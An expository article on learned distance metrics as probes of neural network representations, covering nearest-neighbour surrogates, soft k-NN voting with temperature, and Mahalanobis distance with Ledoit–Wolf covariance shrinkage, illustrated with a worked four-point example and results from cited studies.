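# Learned distance metrics as probes of neural network representations

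## Representations, distances and nearest neighbours

A distance metric is a rule that takes two data points and returns a number for how far apart they are. In a learned distance metric, the rule has adjustable parameters, which an algorithm sets from examples so that points that should count as similar end up close together. *A Survey on Metric Learning for Feature Vectors and Structured Data* (Bellet, Habrard and Sebban, 2013) dates the emergence of metric learning as a research field to 2002. Metric learning has many practical uses, such as recognising faces and ranking documents. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, instead measure distances between the vectors of numbers that an already trained network computes on the way to an answer, and try to learn from those distances which inputs the network handles alike.

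### What a representation is

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. The first layer receives the input (for an image, the brightness of each pixel), every later layer receives the output of the one before it, and the last layer produces the prediction. A network with three layers computes f(x) = f₂(f₁(f₀(x))). Each layer consists of units called neurons, and *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) describes each neuron as computing one dimension of the layer's output. The vector that a layer produces for an input is that layer's representation of the input. The simplest network tested in *DNN or k-NN* (Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro, 2018) has one hidden layer of 640 neurons, so it turns a picture of a handwritten digit into 640 numbers, and then turns those into scores for the ten digits.

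The distance between two images can be measured in more than one way. The raw-input distance compares them pixel by pixel, as the network receives them. A plain representation distance compares their vectors at a chosen layer, usually by Euclidean (straight-line) distance or by cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between the vectors. Neither the raw-input distance nor the plain representation distance involves any fitting.

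The distance between two inputs can differ greatly from the distance between their representations. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the example of a network that predicts the angle at which a face is turned. Photographs of two faces turned the same way may be far apart in pixel space, but the network can learn to place them close together in its deep layers because they are alike for this task. On Wilson's view, learning a representation amounts to learning a measure of similarity for the task.

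### Predicting from stored examples

The nearest-neighbour rule is one of the simplest predictors. It stores labelled examples. Given a new input, called the query, it computes the distance to every stored example and copies the label of the closest one. A common variant, k-NN, predicts the most common label among the k closest examples, sometimes giving closer ones more weight. Apart from the choice of k and of the examples, the prediction depends only on how distance is measured.

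For example, suppose that a representation consists of two numbers. Class A has stored examples at (0, 0) and (0, 4), and class B has them at (1, 1) and (1, 5). The rest of the network is a single threshold that outputs A when the first coordinate is below 0.5 and B otherwise. It classifies all four stored examples correctly.

The network assigns a query at (0.2, 1.2) to class A because its first coordinate is below 0.5. To find the query's nearest neighbour, we can compare squared Euclidean distances, since squaring leaves the order unchanged. The squared distance is 0.2² + 1.2² = 1.48 to (0, 0) and 7.88 to (0, 4). For the class B examples, it is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 to (1, 1) and 15.08 to the other. The closest example is (1, 1), so the nearest-neighbour rule assigns the query to class B.

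This happens because Euclidean distance gives both coordinates equal weight, while the network uses only the first. The query has almost the same second coordinate as (1, 1), and that outweighs a gap of 0.8 on the first.

### The metric matrix

A more flexible distance can weight the coordinates differently. Its square is

d²(x, y) = (x − y)ᵀ M (x − y),

where x − y is the column of coordinate differences, the sign ᵀ turns that column into a row, and M, the metric matrix, is a square table with one row and one column for each coordinate. M has to be positive semidefinite, which means that the expression never comes out negative. If M is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), the formula gives back Euclidean distance. Other numbers on the diagonal multiply the squared difference in each coordinate. Entries off the diagonal bring in products of two differences, and these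 let the metric weight directions that run at a slant to the axes.

Every positive semidefinite M factors as M = AᵀA for some matrix A (unrelated to class A). Substituting this into the formula gives d²(x, y) = ‖Ax − Ay‖², so d is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two points after applying the linear map A to both. Directions that A stretches count for more, and directions that A maps to zero don't count at all. Bellet and colleagues point out that a low-rank M, whose A maps some directions to zero, amounts to a projection into a space of fewer dimensions.

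In the four-point example, either of two choices of M makes the rule agree with the network. The entries are squared distances from the query.

| Stored example | Class | Equal weights | First coordinate weighted 9 | Second coordinate ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | A | 1.48 | 1.80 | 0.04 |
| (0, 4) | A | 7.88 | 8.20 | 0.04 |
| (1, 1) | B | 0.68 | 5.80 | 0.64 |
| (1, 5) | B | 15.08 | 20.20 | 0.64 |

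A weight of 9 on the first coordinate corresponds to a map A that stretches the plane threefold along that axis. This is more than enough to change the query's nearest neighbour from B to A, which happens once the weight passes 7/3. If the second coordinate is ignored entirely, the nearest-neighbour rule returns A exactly when the first coordinate is below 0.5, so it matches the network at every possible query. However, the distance between (0, 0) and (0, 4) is then zero although they are different points, so mathematicians call such a measure a pseudo-distance.

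With a badly chosen M, the rule can fail to separate the classes. For example, if A is the single row (1, −1), only the difference between a point's two coordinates matters. This map sends (0, 0) and (1, 1) to the same point, and the query lies at squared distance 1 from both.

With two coordinates, anyone can pick a good M by eye, but for a layer of 640 neurons M has 205,120 free entries, too many to choose that way. One option is to compute the covariance matrix of the data, a table of how the coordinates vary together, and use its inverse as M. This gives the Mahalanobis distance in the strict sense, though many authors, including Bellet and colleagues, use the name for any M. The other option is to fit M to labels, target distances or the network's outputs, which gives a learned metric.

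### Three questions about one distance

Whether a distance is any good depends on what one wants from it, and there are at least three things to want.

The accuracy of the nearest-neighbour rule is the share of fresh inputs to which it assigns the true label. This measure does not use the network's own answers.

Researchers can also check whether the distance matches a structure they already know. For the turned faces, they would check whether representations lie closer together when the angles do. A good match shows that the layer holds information about the angle, but not that the network uses it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) stress this gap in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* when discussing probes, the small classifiers that researchers train on a network's internal vectors. In the four-point example, a distance could perfectly track the second coordinate of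 the representation, even though that coordinate doesn't affect any of the network's answers.

A distance can be judged by whether the nearest-neighbour rule using it reproduces the network's own outputs. The rule then acts as a surrogate, a simpler predictor that stands in for the network. The measure is agreement, the share of inputs on which the two give the same answer, right or wrong. Agreement does not require true labels, and the example specifies none for the query at (0.2, 1.2). If the true label is B, the rule with equal weights is right and the network is wrong, but the distance still fails to account for what the network did.

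(All three questions concern distances between inputs to one network, unlike the scores in the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), which compare a pair of networks.)

Two predictors can both be fairly accurate and still disagree on many inputs. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, give the arithmetic for one model that is right on 75% of test points and another that is right on 95%. Out of 100 images, the first gets 25 wrong and the second gets 5 wrong. If those errors fall on different images, the models disagree on 30 and agree on 70. Even if the weaker model also gets wrong every image the better one gets wrong, they can agree on at most 80. A nearest-neighbour rule with 75% accuracy might therefore give a different answer from a network with 95% accuracy on 30% of inputs.

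Agreement can also be high when accuracy is mediocre. Stanton and colleagues study distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. They trained a small teacher on just 200 handwritten digits, which left it 84% to 86% accurate, and then trained an identical student to copy it on a very large set of images. The student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images, including ones the teacher got wrong. With a larger network and a harder set of photographs, students were sometimes more accurate than their teacher, which is possible only when the copy is imperfect. Tuning a surrogate for accuracy alone may therefore make it less like the network it is meant to copy.

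The choice of layer matters here as much as the choice of M. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, took 1,000 test images from each of two datasets and compared the network's label for each image with that of the nearest training image by cosine distance. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the labels matched for 32.8% of images at the first layer they examined and 88.1% at the last. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, agreement rose from 96.2% to 99.8%. The MNIST result is less informative because the task is so easy that the network and almost any sensible distance both give the right digit. Cohen and colleagues measured accuracy and agreement separately. On ordinary test data, their k-NN, applied just before the final layer, was about as accurate as the network, and for the deepest networks it also gave the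 same label almost every time. The resemblance weakened when they made the network overfit, memorising its training set at the expense of accuracy on new data.

### Explaining a prediction by its neighbours

Researchers hope to use these distances to explain a network's decisions by example. If a distance reproduces a network's outputs, the nearest stored examples are candidate answers to Papernot and McDaniel's question, "Why did the model decide that?" People can inspect a training image much more easily than a vector of 640 numbers. *Comparables XAI* (2026) describes how a user who sees a similar case with the model's prediction for it expects a similar prediction for the case in question. A stored case can instead carry the actual value, which supports a conclusion about the world rather than about the model.

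Keane and Kenny (2019), in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*, describe a network that read a handwritten 6 as a 0. The nearest training images help explain the mistake, because they look very like a 6 but are labelled 0. Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, found a similar case in text. They trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Given a sentence about a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt who "jumped into the air", BERT wrongly judged that the man's feet being off the ground contradicted it. The four nearest training examples all mentioned colours of clothing or objects, and all were labelled "contradiction". This suggests that BERT had learned to treat colour words as a sign of contradiction, and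 a separate method that scores the importance of individual words also picked out the colours.

Cases like these may be too persuasive, since a reader will find an explanation for almost any set of neighbours. A stricter test is to delete the neighbours, retrain the network and see what changes. Rajani and colleagues removed the 10% of 1,666 training examples that their rule retrieved most often. BERT's performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when they removed the same number at random. The retrieved examples therefore matter to the network as a group.

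The evidence is weaker for single predictions. Yadav and Chaudhuri deleted the nearest neighbours of individual test images and retrained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, 21.2% of the predicted labels changed after they deleted one neighbour, and 19.5% after twenty. If the neighbours were responsible for the predictions, deleting twenty should have changed more labels than deleting one, so these results suggest that much of the change came from the retraining itself.

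"The training examples behind a prediction" can mean the examples that the network represents similarly to the input, or the examples whose removal would change the prediction. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve ways of crediting training documents for a language model's output. They found low agreement between families of methods, including those based on internal representations and those that estimate the effect of training on a document.

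Madsen and colleagues accordingly claim only similarity, not causation, for the examples their model retrieves. They also require the similarity to reflect the model's actual representation rather than a metric imposed from outside, and they hold that this is guaranteed when retrieval uses the same representation as the prediction. The four-point example shows that this guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because Euclidean distance is computed there on the same representation that the threshold is applied to, yet it still selects an example of class B to explain the answer A. Euclidean distance weights all dimensions equally, which is itself a choice of M. A learned metric is another choice, and only a comparison with the network's outputs can show whether it is closer to what the network computes.

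## Soft nearest-neighbour voting

Soft-kNN imitates a network by letting many stored examples vote, with each vote counting for less the farther the example lies from the query. Copying only the closest example's label is cruder, because that label can flip when the query moves slightly, while most classifiers output class probabilities that change gradually.

### How the vote works

The rule takes a query x and stored examples x₁, …, x_N with stored answers y₁, …, y_N. It has four steps:

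1. Compute the squared distance d²(x, xᵢ) to each stored example, using the metric matrix M of interest.
2. Turn each squared distance into a raw weight exp(−d²/T), where exp is the exponential function and T is a positive number, the temperature. The raw weight is 1 at distance zero and shrinks towards 0 as the distance grows.
3. Divide each raw weight by the sum of all of them, so that the weights add up to 1.
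4. Multiply each stored answer by its weight and add up the results.

In one line,

p(x) = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−d²(x, xᵢ)/T) / Σⱼ exp(−d²(x, xⱼ)/T).

For classification, each yᵢ is a list with a 1 for the example's class and a 0 for every other class, so the entries of p(x) are the classes' shares of the vote. Steps 2 and 3 together are a softmax, which most classifiers use to turn final scores into probabilities. The documentation of DeepTab, a current software library for tabular data, lists nearly the same steps for one of its experimental models.

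In the four-point example, the squared Euclidean distances from the query at (0.2, 1.2) were 1.48 and 7.88 for class A and 0.68 and 15.08 for class B. At T = 1, the raw weights are 0.2276 and 0.0004 for A, and 0.5066 and less than a millionth for B. Class A's weights sum to 0.2280 out of a total of 0.7346, which gives it a probability of 0.31. The vote goes to B, as it did with a single neighbour, while the network predicts A.

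### Temperature

The temperature sets how quickly the weights fall with squared distance. At T = 0.1, nearly all the weight goes to the closest example, (1, 1), and the probability of A drops to about 0.0003. At T = 10, that probability rises to 0.53. The vote switches from B to A at about T = 4.5, even though the distances stay the same.

At high temperatures exp(−d²/T) is close to 1 − d²/T, so if the classes have equally many examples, the vote goes to the class with the smaller average squared distance. That average is 4.68 for A and 7.88 for B, because B's second example is far away at (1, 5). The vote now matches the network's answer, but only by accident, since both coordinates still count equally. For another query at (0.2, 4), which the network also assigns to A, the probability of A is 0.83 at T = 1 and 0.49 at T = 10, so the higher temperature that corrects the first query's answer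 makes this one wrong.

As T approaches 0, soft-kNN becomes the ordinary nearest-neighbour rule. As T grows very large, all stored examples get the same weight, so the output for every query is the class frequencies in the stored set, which here are one half each.

The table gives the probability of A at (0.2, 1.2) for the three distances introduced with the example.

| Distance | T = 0.1 | T = 1 | T = 10 |
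|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.0003 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| First coordinate weighted 9 | above 0.9999 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Second coordinate ignored | 0.998 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

The distance that ignores the second coordinate gives the same label as the network at every query and every temperature. At T = 1, however, it gives A a probability of only 0.65, while the distance with weight 9 gives 0.98. If the network gave A a probability of 0.99, the distance with weight 9 would match it better at T = 1, even though a lower temperature would remove the first distance's disadvantage.

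Only the ratio d²/T matters in the formula, so multiplying M by 4 has the same effect as dividing T by 4. Pixel differences and hidden-layer vectors come in different units, so a temperature that suits one may be wrong for the other. If T is too low, the nearest neighbour alone decides the vote, and if it is too high, the vote only reflects how many examples each class has. Comparing distances therefore requires tuning T separately for each one, on data not used in the final test.

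### Who votes, and with what answers

The vote can include every stored example or only the k nearest. The choice matters most when distances are bounded. For example, the squared Euclidean distance between vectors of length 1 never exceeds 4. At T = 1, the farthest possible example therefore has a raw weight of e⁻⁴, or about 0.018, and a thousand such examples together outweigh a perfect match by about 18 to 1. Lowering the temperature or using only the k nearest examples reduces this effect, but the second option makes the output jump whenever an example enters or leaves the k nearest.

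*Soft k-NN* (2020), a teaching note, shows how to soften the cutoff as well. A first round of voting with a very low temperature picks out the nearest example. A second round adds a large penalty to that example's distance and so picks out the next nearest, and this continues for k rounds. The prediction is the average over the rounds. With moderate temperatures and penalties, every step becomes smooth, so gradient descent can adjust the whole procedure, as it does when training a network.

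The stored answers can be labels from the training set or the network's own outputs. A vote over labels estimates the correct answer for inputs like the query, while a vote over outputs estimates what the network would answer, which is the purpose of a surrogate. Both votes are weighted averages, so they can't leave the range of the stored answers. They give the same result in the four-point example because the network classifies all four stored points correctly. They differ when the training set contains wrong labels that the network has not memorised.

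Rajani and colleagues used this difference to find mislabelled training examples. They deliberately mislabelled 10% of the training set, trained BERT on it, and compared the model's prediction for each validation example with the label of the nearest training example. Where the two differed, they flagged the training example as suspect. Of the flagged examples, 84% were mislabelled, and the flags caught 73% of the wrong labels. To find as many by picking the examples with the highest training loss, they would have had to go through about 65% of the training set. Here a mismatch between vote and network pointed to faults in the data rather than in the distance.

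### Kernel regression and exemplar models

The formula is much older than its use on neural networks. In 1964 Nadaraya and Watson each proposed estimating an unknown function by a locally weighted average of the observed values, a method called kernel regression. The kernel is the function that turns a distance into a weight. A Gaussian kernel of width σ gives the weight exp(−d²/2σ²), so soft-kNN over all stored examples is kernel regression with this kernel and T = 2σ².

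Psychologists came to a similar formula through experiments on generalisation, the tendency to expect from a new stimulus what one has learned about a similar one. Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, report that generalisation falls off almost exactly as an exponential function of distance. Researchers measure this distance in a space reconstructed by multidimensional scaling, which places stimuli closer together the more similar they seem. Shepard had derived the law in 1987 from the idea that a learner takes the stimulus to lie in a region, of unknown location, size and shape, where every stimulus has the same consequence. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) extends the evidence to three sets of natural images, with judgments from 2,406 people in the United States.

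Shepard's law uses exp(−d), not exp(−d²). The two are equal at d = 1, but at d = 3 exp(−d) is about 0.05 and exp(−d²) is about 0.0001, so distant examples have far more influence under Shepard's law.

Nosofsky built a model of classification on this kind of similarity in 1986. The model, described in *The generalized context model* (2012), assumes that people represent a category such as birds by storing individual examples, called exemplars, and classify a new object by its similarity to them. *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory*, a recent commentary, gives the distance d between two objects as a weighted sum of their absolute differences on each dimension. The attention weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Similarity is exp(−cd), where c is a sensitivity parameter that corresponds to 1/T.

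The attention weights play the same role as the diagonal entries of M, except that the differences they multiply are not squared. With equal attention to both coordinates, the stored example closest to the query at (0.2, 1.2) is still (1, 1), from class B. Once the attention weight on the first coordinate exceeds 0.625, the closest is (0, 0), from class A. Because the weights must add up to 1, they set only the relative importance of the dimensions, and c sets the overall scale. Rescaling the weights therefore can't offset a change in c, whereas rescaling M can offset a change in T.

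Fitting attention weights to people's choices is thus a way of learning a diagonal metric. It closely resembles building a surrogate for a network, because the weights are fitted to the participants' answers, whether or not those answers were right. *Capturing human categorization of natural images* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) used machine-learning methods to represent 10,000 photographs from ten categories and fitted cognitive models to more than 500,000 human judgments of them. Rich image representations combined with flexible cognitive models predicted people's choices best.

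### Tuning the weights and the width together

Lowe (1993), in *Similarity Metric Learning for a Variable-Kernel Classifier*, fitted the metric and the kernel width together. The metric has one weight for each input feature, so M is again diagonal, and about ten nearest neighbours vote with Gaussian weights. For each query, the kernel width σ is a factor r times the average distance to the closest few neighbours, so the kernel is narrower where stored examples are dense and wider where they are sparse. Doubling every feature weight also doubles σ and leaves the vote unchanged, so the metric's overall scale no longer acts as a temperature.

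Lowe chose the feature weights and r by leave-one-out cross-validation. The algorithm predicts each training example from all the others, adds up the squared errors, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the total. Each example must be left out of its own prediction because it would otherwise be its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, and would predict itself perfectly.

An artificial problem shows how much the weights can matter. Two inputs were each 0 or 1 plus noise, and the class depended on whether exactly one of them was 1 before the noise was added. Two more inputs were noisier copies of the first two, and four were pure noise. With 100 training examples, the plain nearest-neighbour rule was right on 54.3% of test cases, hardly better than guessing. After fitting, the method was right on 94.6%. It gave high weights to the two cleanest inputs, slightly lower weights to the copies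 and very low weights to the pure noise. No single input correlates with the class, so a method that scores inputs one at a time would have missed the useful ones.

Lowe's method got 73.4% of letters right on a standard task of pronouncing English letters in context, compared with 53.1% for plain nearest neighbours and 70.6% for a neural network. It had 8 adjustable parameters, compared with the network's 18,629.

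On spoken vowels, Lowe's method reached 61% accuracy, compared with 56% for plain nearest neighbours. The feature weights had barely moved from their starting value of 1, and Lowe credits the gain to the variable kernel. Because the comparison changed both the metric and the kernel width, a researcher who looked only at the accuracies could easily have credited the metric. Lowe also had to bar examples from the same speaker from voting on each other during fitting, because the test speakers were new and the weights would otherwise have adapted to recognising a vowel from the same voice.

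### Votes on hidden layers

In 2018, Papernot and McDaniel applied the vote to the layers of a trained network with Deep k-Nearest Neighbors. At every layer, the method finds the 75 training examples whose representations are most similar to the input's by cosine similarity, and weights them equally. For each candidate class, it counts the neighbours across all layers whose true label is different. It computes the same total for each example in a held-out set, using that example's correct label. The candidate's score is the share of held-out examples whose total is at least as high. The method predicts the class with the highest score, which Papernot and McDaniel call the prediction's credibility.

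The vote hardly changed accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, it was right 90.9% of the time and the network 90.6%. The credibility was more useful on inputs unlike the training data. When the network trained on handwritten digits was shown letters, it gave its answers an average probability of 33%, while their average credibility was 6%.

However, the method is a poor surrogate for the network, as its success against attacks shows. Papernot and McDaniel altered images of digits slightly to fool the network. Under one attack, the network was right on 0.7% of the altered images and the vote on 94.4%, so the two can have agreed on at most 6.3%. The early layers still placed most of the altered images near others of their true class, and those neighbours outvoted the ones at later layers. This makes the vote useful as a defence, although under another attack it recovered the true class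 of only 16.8% of images, but it doesn't explain the network's mistakes.

Rajani and colleagues used only the last layer and weighted the votes with the softmax formula, tuning T for each model. Before measuring distances, they subtracted each coordinate's mean and divided by its standard deviation. Their "Euclidean" distance is therefore a metric with a diagonal M that gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot.

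They kept the network's answer when its confidence exceeded a threshold and otherwise used the vote. Most accuracy gains were small. BERT went from 75.7% to 75.8% on one set of sentence pairs and from 47.2% to 48.5% on a harder one. The largest gain was 3.5 percentage points, for a related model, RoBERTa. Accuracy can improve this way only if the vote and the network disagree on some of the inputs where the network is unsure, which are also the inputs where a surrogate is hardest to get right.

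### Learned neighbour masks

*Nearness of Neighbors Attention for Regression in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Susman, Suárez-Fariñas and Colonel, 2025) replaces the final layer of a network that predicts a number, such as a price, with a soft vote called NONA. An algorithm learns how sharply to cut off distant neighbours. The other examples in the same small batch vote on each example's value, and training adjusts the layers below to reduce the prediction error.

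NONA also has a mask, SoftStep, which multiplies each neighbour's raw weight by a number between 0 and 1. In one version, neighbours below a lower similarity threshold get 0, those above an upper threshold get 1, and a third parameter shapes the curve in between. A small layer can compute these settings from the query's representation, so each query gets its own cutoff. A single M can't do this because it applies the same distance everywhere.

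Susman and colleagues work out which weights minimise the squared error in training. Suppose an example has the value 5 and its two neighbours have values 4 and 8. The error is zero when the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, since 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5. If both neighbours have higher values than the example, the error is smallest when all the weight goes to the neighbour with the closer value. Training therefore pulls representations together in proportion to how close their values are.

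They tested NONA on ten datasets of images, sound and text. It reduced squared error by a median of 32.2% compared with an ordinary final layer. The table shows four of the datasets, with errors multiplied by 1,000.

| Task | Ordinary final layer | k-NN on that network | NONA | k-NN on the NONA network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age from X-rays | 5.12 | 5.56 | 4.13 | 4.03 |
| Steering angle from video | 0.435 | 0.732 | 0.358 | 0.239 |
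| Age from coughs | 39.7 | 23.2 | 21.2 | 23.2 |
| House price from photographs | 303 | 20.0 | 13.2 | 14.7 |

Most of NONA's advantage on the house prices comes from the first network's poor final layer, since ordinary k-NN on that network's representations already cut the error from 303 to 20.0. On six of the ten datasets, k-NN on the NONA network's representations did better than NONA itself, though the difference across all ten was not statistically significant. Susman and colleagues suggest that their mask may be the cause, because the version they selected has no adjustable threshold for rejecting neighbours outright. They selected it after trials on the bone-age data alone.

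*SoftStep* presents the mask as a general module for learning similarity between representations and proposes using it to compare different networks. *Run like a Neural Network, Explain like K-Nearest Neighbor* describes another trainable neighbour model, designed so that people can trace its predictions to similar cases.

The k-NN results on the ordinary network are more relevant than NONA's for studying an existing network, because NONA changes the representations to suit the vote. In those results, k-NN was less accurate than the network's own final layer on bone age and steering angle, but more accurate on coughs and house prices. All these errors are measured against the true values, not the network's own outputs.

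## Mahalanobis distance with a shrunk covariance

Soft-kNN works with any metric matrix M. The Mahalanobis distance, which P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936, measures the difference between two representations relative to how much representations usually vary in that direction. In its basic form, it computes M from the data without labels or training.

### Whitening

Suppose one neuron's output has a standard deviation of 10 across the stored examples and another's has a standard deviation of 0.1. A gap of 5 between two inputs on the first neuron is only half a standard deviation, while a gap of 1 on the second is ten standard deviations. Squared Euclidean distance still counts the first gap 25 times as heavily. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, as Rajani and colleagues did, corrects this but ignores correlations, so if 50 neurons rise and fall together, the distance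 counts one difference 50 times.

Whitening removes both the unequal spread and the correlations. It has three steps:

1. Compute the covariance matrix S of the stored representations.
2. Find the principal directions of S, which are perpendicular to each other and along which the data are uncorrelated. The variance along direction i is the eigenvalue sᵢ.
3. Express each representation by its coordinates along these directions, and divide coordinate i by √sᵢ.

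Every direction now has variance 1, and the Mahalanobis distance is the Euclidean distance between the whitened points. If the difference x − y has component cᵢ along direction i, then

d²(x, y) = Σᵢ cᵢ²/sᵢ = (x − y)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − y).

A direction with variance 100 therefore gets a weight of 0.01, and one with variance 0.01 gets a weight of 100.

In the four-point example, the stored points have covariance S = [[0.25, 0.25], [0.25, 4.25]], whose inverse is M = [[4.25, −0.25], [−0.25, 0.25]]. The principal directions lie within 4 degrees of the coordinate axes, and M gives most of the weight to the first coordinate, the one the network uses. Under M, the squared distances from the query at (0.2, 1.2) are 0.41 and 2.41 to the class A examples, and 2.81 and 4.81 to the class B examples. At T = 1, soft-kNN gives A a probability of 0.92, compared with 0.31 under Euclidean distance.

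This success is partly luck, because S depends only on the representations and not on how the network uses them. If the network had applied its threshold to the second coordinate instead, S would have been the same, and whitening would have discounted the only coordinate the network used.

Whitening does have one advantage that doesn't depend on luck. Suppose that someone multiplies a layer's representations by an invertible matrix and adjusts the next layer's weights to undo the change. The network still gives the same output for every input. Euclidean distances between the representations change, perhaps drastically, but Mahalanobis distances don't, because S changes along with the data. (Researchers can use the same idea to compare the directions of two probes.)

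### Too few examples

Inverting S is risky when the layer has many neurons. With 640 neurons and 500 stored examples, the sample has no variance in at least 140 directions, so S has no inverse. Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, show that even with more examples than neurons, the largest sample eigenvalues tend to be too large and the smallest too small. They compare estimating the covariance of 100 variables from 200 observations to estimating the variance of one variable from two observations.

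The errors are largest for the largest and smallest eigenvalues because the principal directions are estimated from the same sample as the variances. The direction with the smallest sample variance is selected partly because the sample happened to vary little along it, so its eigenvalue is too small. Inverting the covariance then gives that direction too much weight in the distance.

For example, suppose the 640 neurons are uncorrelated and all have a true variance of 1, so that every direction should count equally. With 1,280 examples, the sample eigenvalues range from about 0.09 to 2.9, according to a formula that Marčenko and Pastur proved for large matrices. The Mahalanobis distance would give some directions 34 times as much weight as others, purely because of sampling error. With 64,000 examples, the ratio falls to about 1.5.

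### Shrinking the covariance

The usual remedy is to blend S with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

S_λ = (1 − λ)S + λs̄I.

Here s̄ is the mean of the eigenvalues, and λ is between 0 and 1. The principal directions stay the same, but each eigenvalue sᵢ becomes (1 − λ)sᵢ + λs̄, which is closer to the mean. Every eigenvalue is then at least λs̄, so when λ is above 0, S_λ has an inverse and no direction has a weight above 1/(λs̄). In the case with 1,280 examples, setting λ to 0.5 reduces the ratio between the largest and smallest weights from 34 to 3.6.

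At λ = 0, the distance is the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. At λ = 1, its square is the squared Euclidean distance divided by s̄, so the neighbours are in the same order as under Euclidean distance. In the four-point example s̄ is 2.25, and the query's results at T = 1 are as follows.

| λ | Squared distance to (0, 0), class A | Squared distance to (1, 1), class B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
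| 0 | 0.41 | 2.81 | 0.92 |
| 0.18 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

The nearest neighbour changes from A to B at λ = 4/7, or about 0.57. The vote changes slightly later, at about 0.67, because A's second example is closer to the query than B's.

Shrinkage makes the distance depend on the units of the original coordinates, because s̄I does. When λ is above 0, the distance is no longer invariant to invertible linear changes in the representation.

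### Choosing λ

Ledoit and Wolf choose the λ that brings S_λ closest to the true covariance, measured by the expected squared error over all entries of the matrix. The best value is

λ = β²/(α² + β²),

where β² is the expected squared error of S and α² is the squared gap between the true covariance and s̄I. A noisy S calls for more shrinkage, and so does a true covariance that is already close to s̄I. At the best λ, the expected squared error is lower than that of S by exactly the fraction λ.

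Both quantities depend on the unknown true covariance, but they can be estimated from the sample. The squared gap between S and s̄I estimates α² + β². S is an average of one matrix per example, formed from that example's deviations from the mean. Ledoit and Wolf estimate β² from how much these matrices differ from one another, because the more they differ, the less reliable their average is. For the four points, the estimates are 0.75 for β² and 4.06 for the sum, so λ is 0.18, the value in the table's second row. The theory assumes large samples, so four points are far too few, but simulations suggest that it works well from about 20 observations and 20 variables.

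This λ need not be the best one for reproducing a network's predictions, partly because it minimises the error in the covariance, while the distance uses the inverse. Suppose two directions have true variances of 100 and 0.1, and both estimates are 0.1 too high. The two errors contribute equally to the squared error, but the first direction's weight barely changes, while the second's falls from 10 to 5. *Quadratic Shrinkage for Large Covariance Matrices*, a later paper by Ledoit and Wolf, shrinks the inverse eigenvalues instead. *Cross-Validated Loss-Based Covariance Matrix Estimator Selection in High Dimensions* (2021) reviews other methods that give each eigenvalue its own shrinkage factor.

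A more basic reason is that even the exact covariance doesn't show which directions the network uses. In the four-point example, the probability assigned to the network's answer is highest at λ = 0, although the Ledoit–Wolf formula gives λ = 0.18. If a different network used the same representations, the best value could be 1.

Another option is to choose the λ that works best for the task. *Cross-validated covariance estimators for high-dimensional minimum-variance portfolios* (2019) does this in finance, choosing λ by cross-validation instead of the formula. For a surrogate, one can try several values and keep the one with the highest agreement on held-out inputs. Since λ also changes the overall scale of the distances, the temperature has to be tuned along with it.

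### Total and within-class covariance

The total covariance S measures how all the stored examples vary around their common mean, so it includes the differences between classes that a classifier needs to detect. If the class means are far apart along some direction, the variance in that direction is large, and whitening gives that direction less weight.

Within-class covariance avoids this by subtracting each class's own mean before computing the variances, then pooling them over all classes. It measures only how much members of the same class differ from one another. It requires class labels, but for a surrogate, the network's predicted classes can replace them.

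In the four-point example, the two members of each class have the same first coordinate, so the within-class covariance is [[0, 0], [0, 4]]. The first coordinate separates the classes perfectly and should have a very large weight, but the matrix has no inverse. With λ = 0.1, the eigenvalues become 0.2 and 3.8, so the first coordinate counts 19 times as heavily as the second. A's probability at T = 1 is then 0.94.

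A common alternative to shrinkage is the pseudo-inverse, which gives zero weight to any direction with zero variance. *Igeood* (2022) describes using it on network representations, whose covariance matrices often have no inverse. Ignoring a zero-variance direction is harmless if it belongs to a neuron that is never active. In the four-point example, however, the pseudo-inverse discards the first coordinate, and the nearest neighbour is again (1, 1), from class B.

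### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Researchers have mainly used Mahalanobis distance on network representations to detect inputs unlike the training data. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee and colleagues (2018) compute the mean representation of each class and a single within-class covariance shared by all classes. They treat an input as unfamiliar if its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean is large.

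Lee and colleagues justify the method by a link to the softmax classifier. Suppose that the representations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with its own mean μ and a covariance Σ shared by all classes. The log-probability of each class then contains the term −½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ). The part that is quadratic in x is the same for every class, so it cancels when the classes are compared. This leaves a linear score for each class, as in the last layer of an ordinary classifier. From this, they suggest that the representations in a trained classifier might also be Gaussian with a shared covariance. However, the converse does not follow, because a classifier with linear scores can have representations with many other distributions.

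They found that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as the network on three image datasets. This result doesn't show how often the two methods gave the same answer, because it compares only their accuracy.

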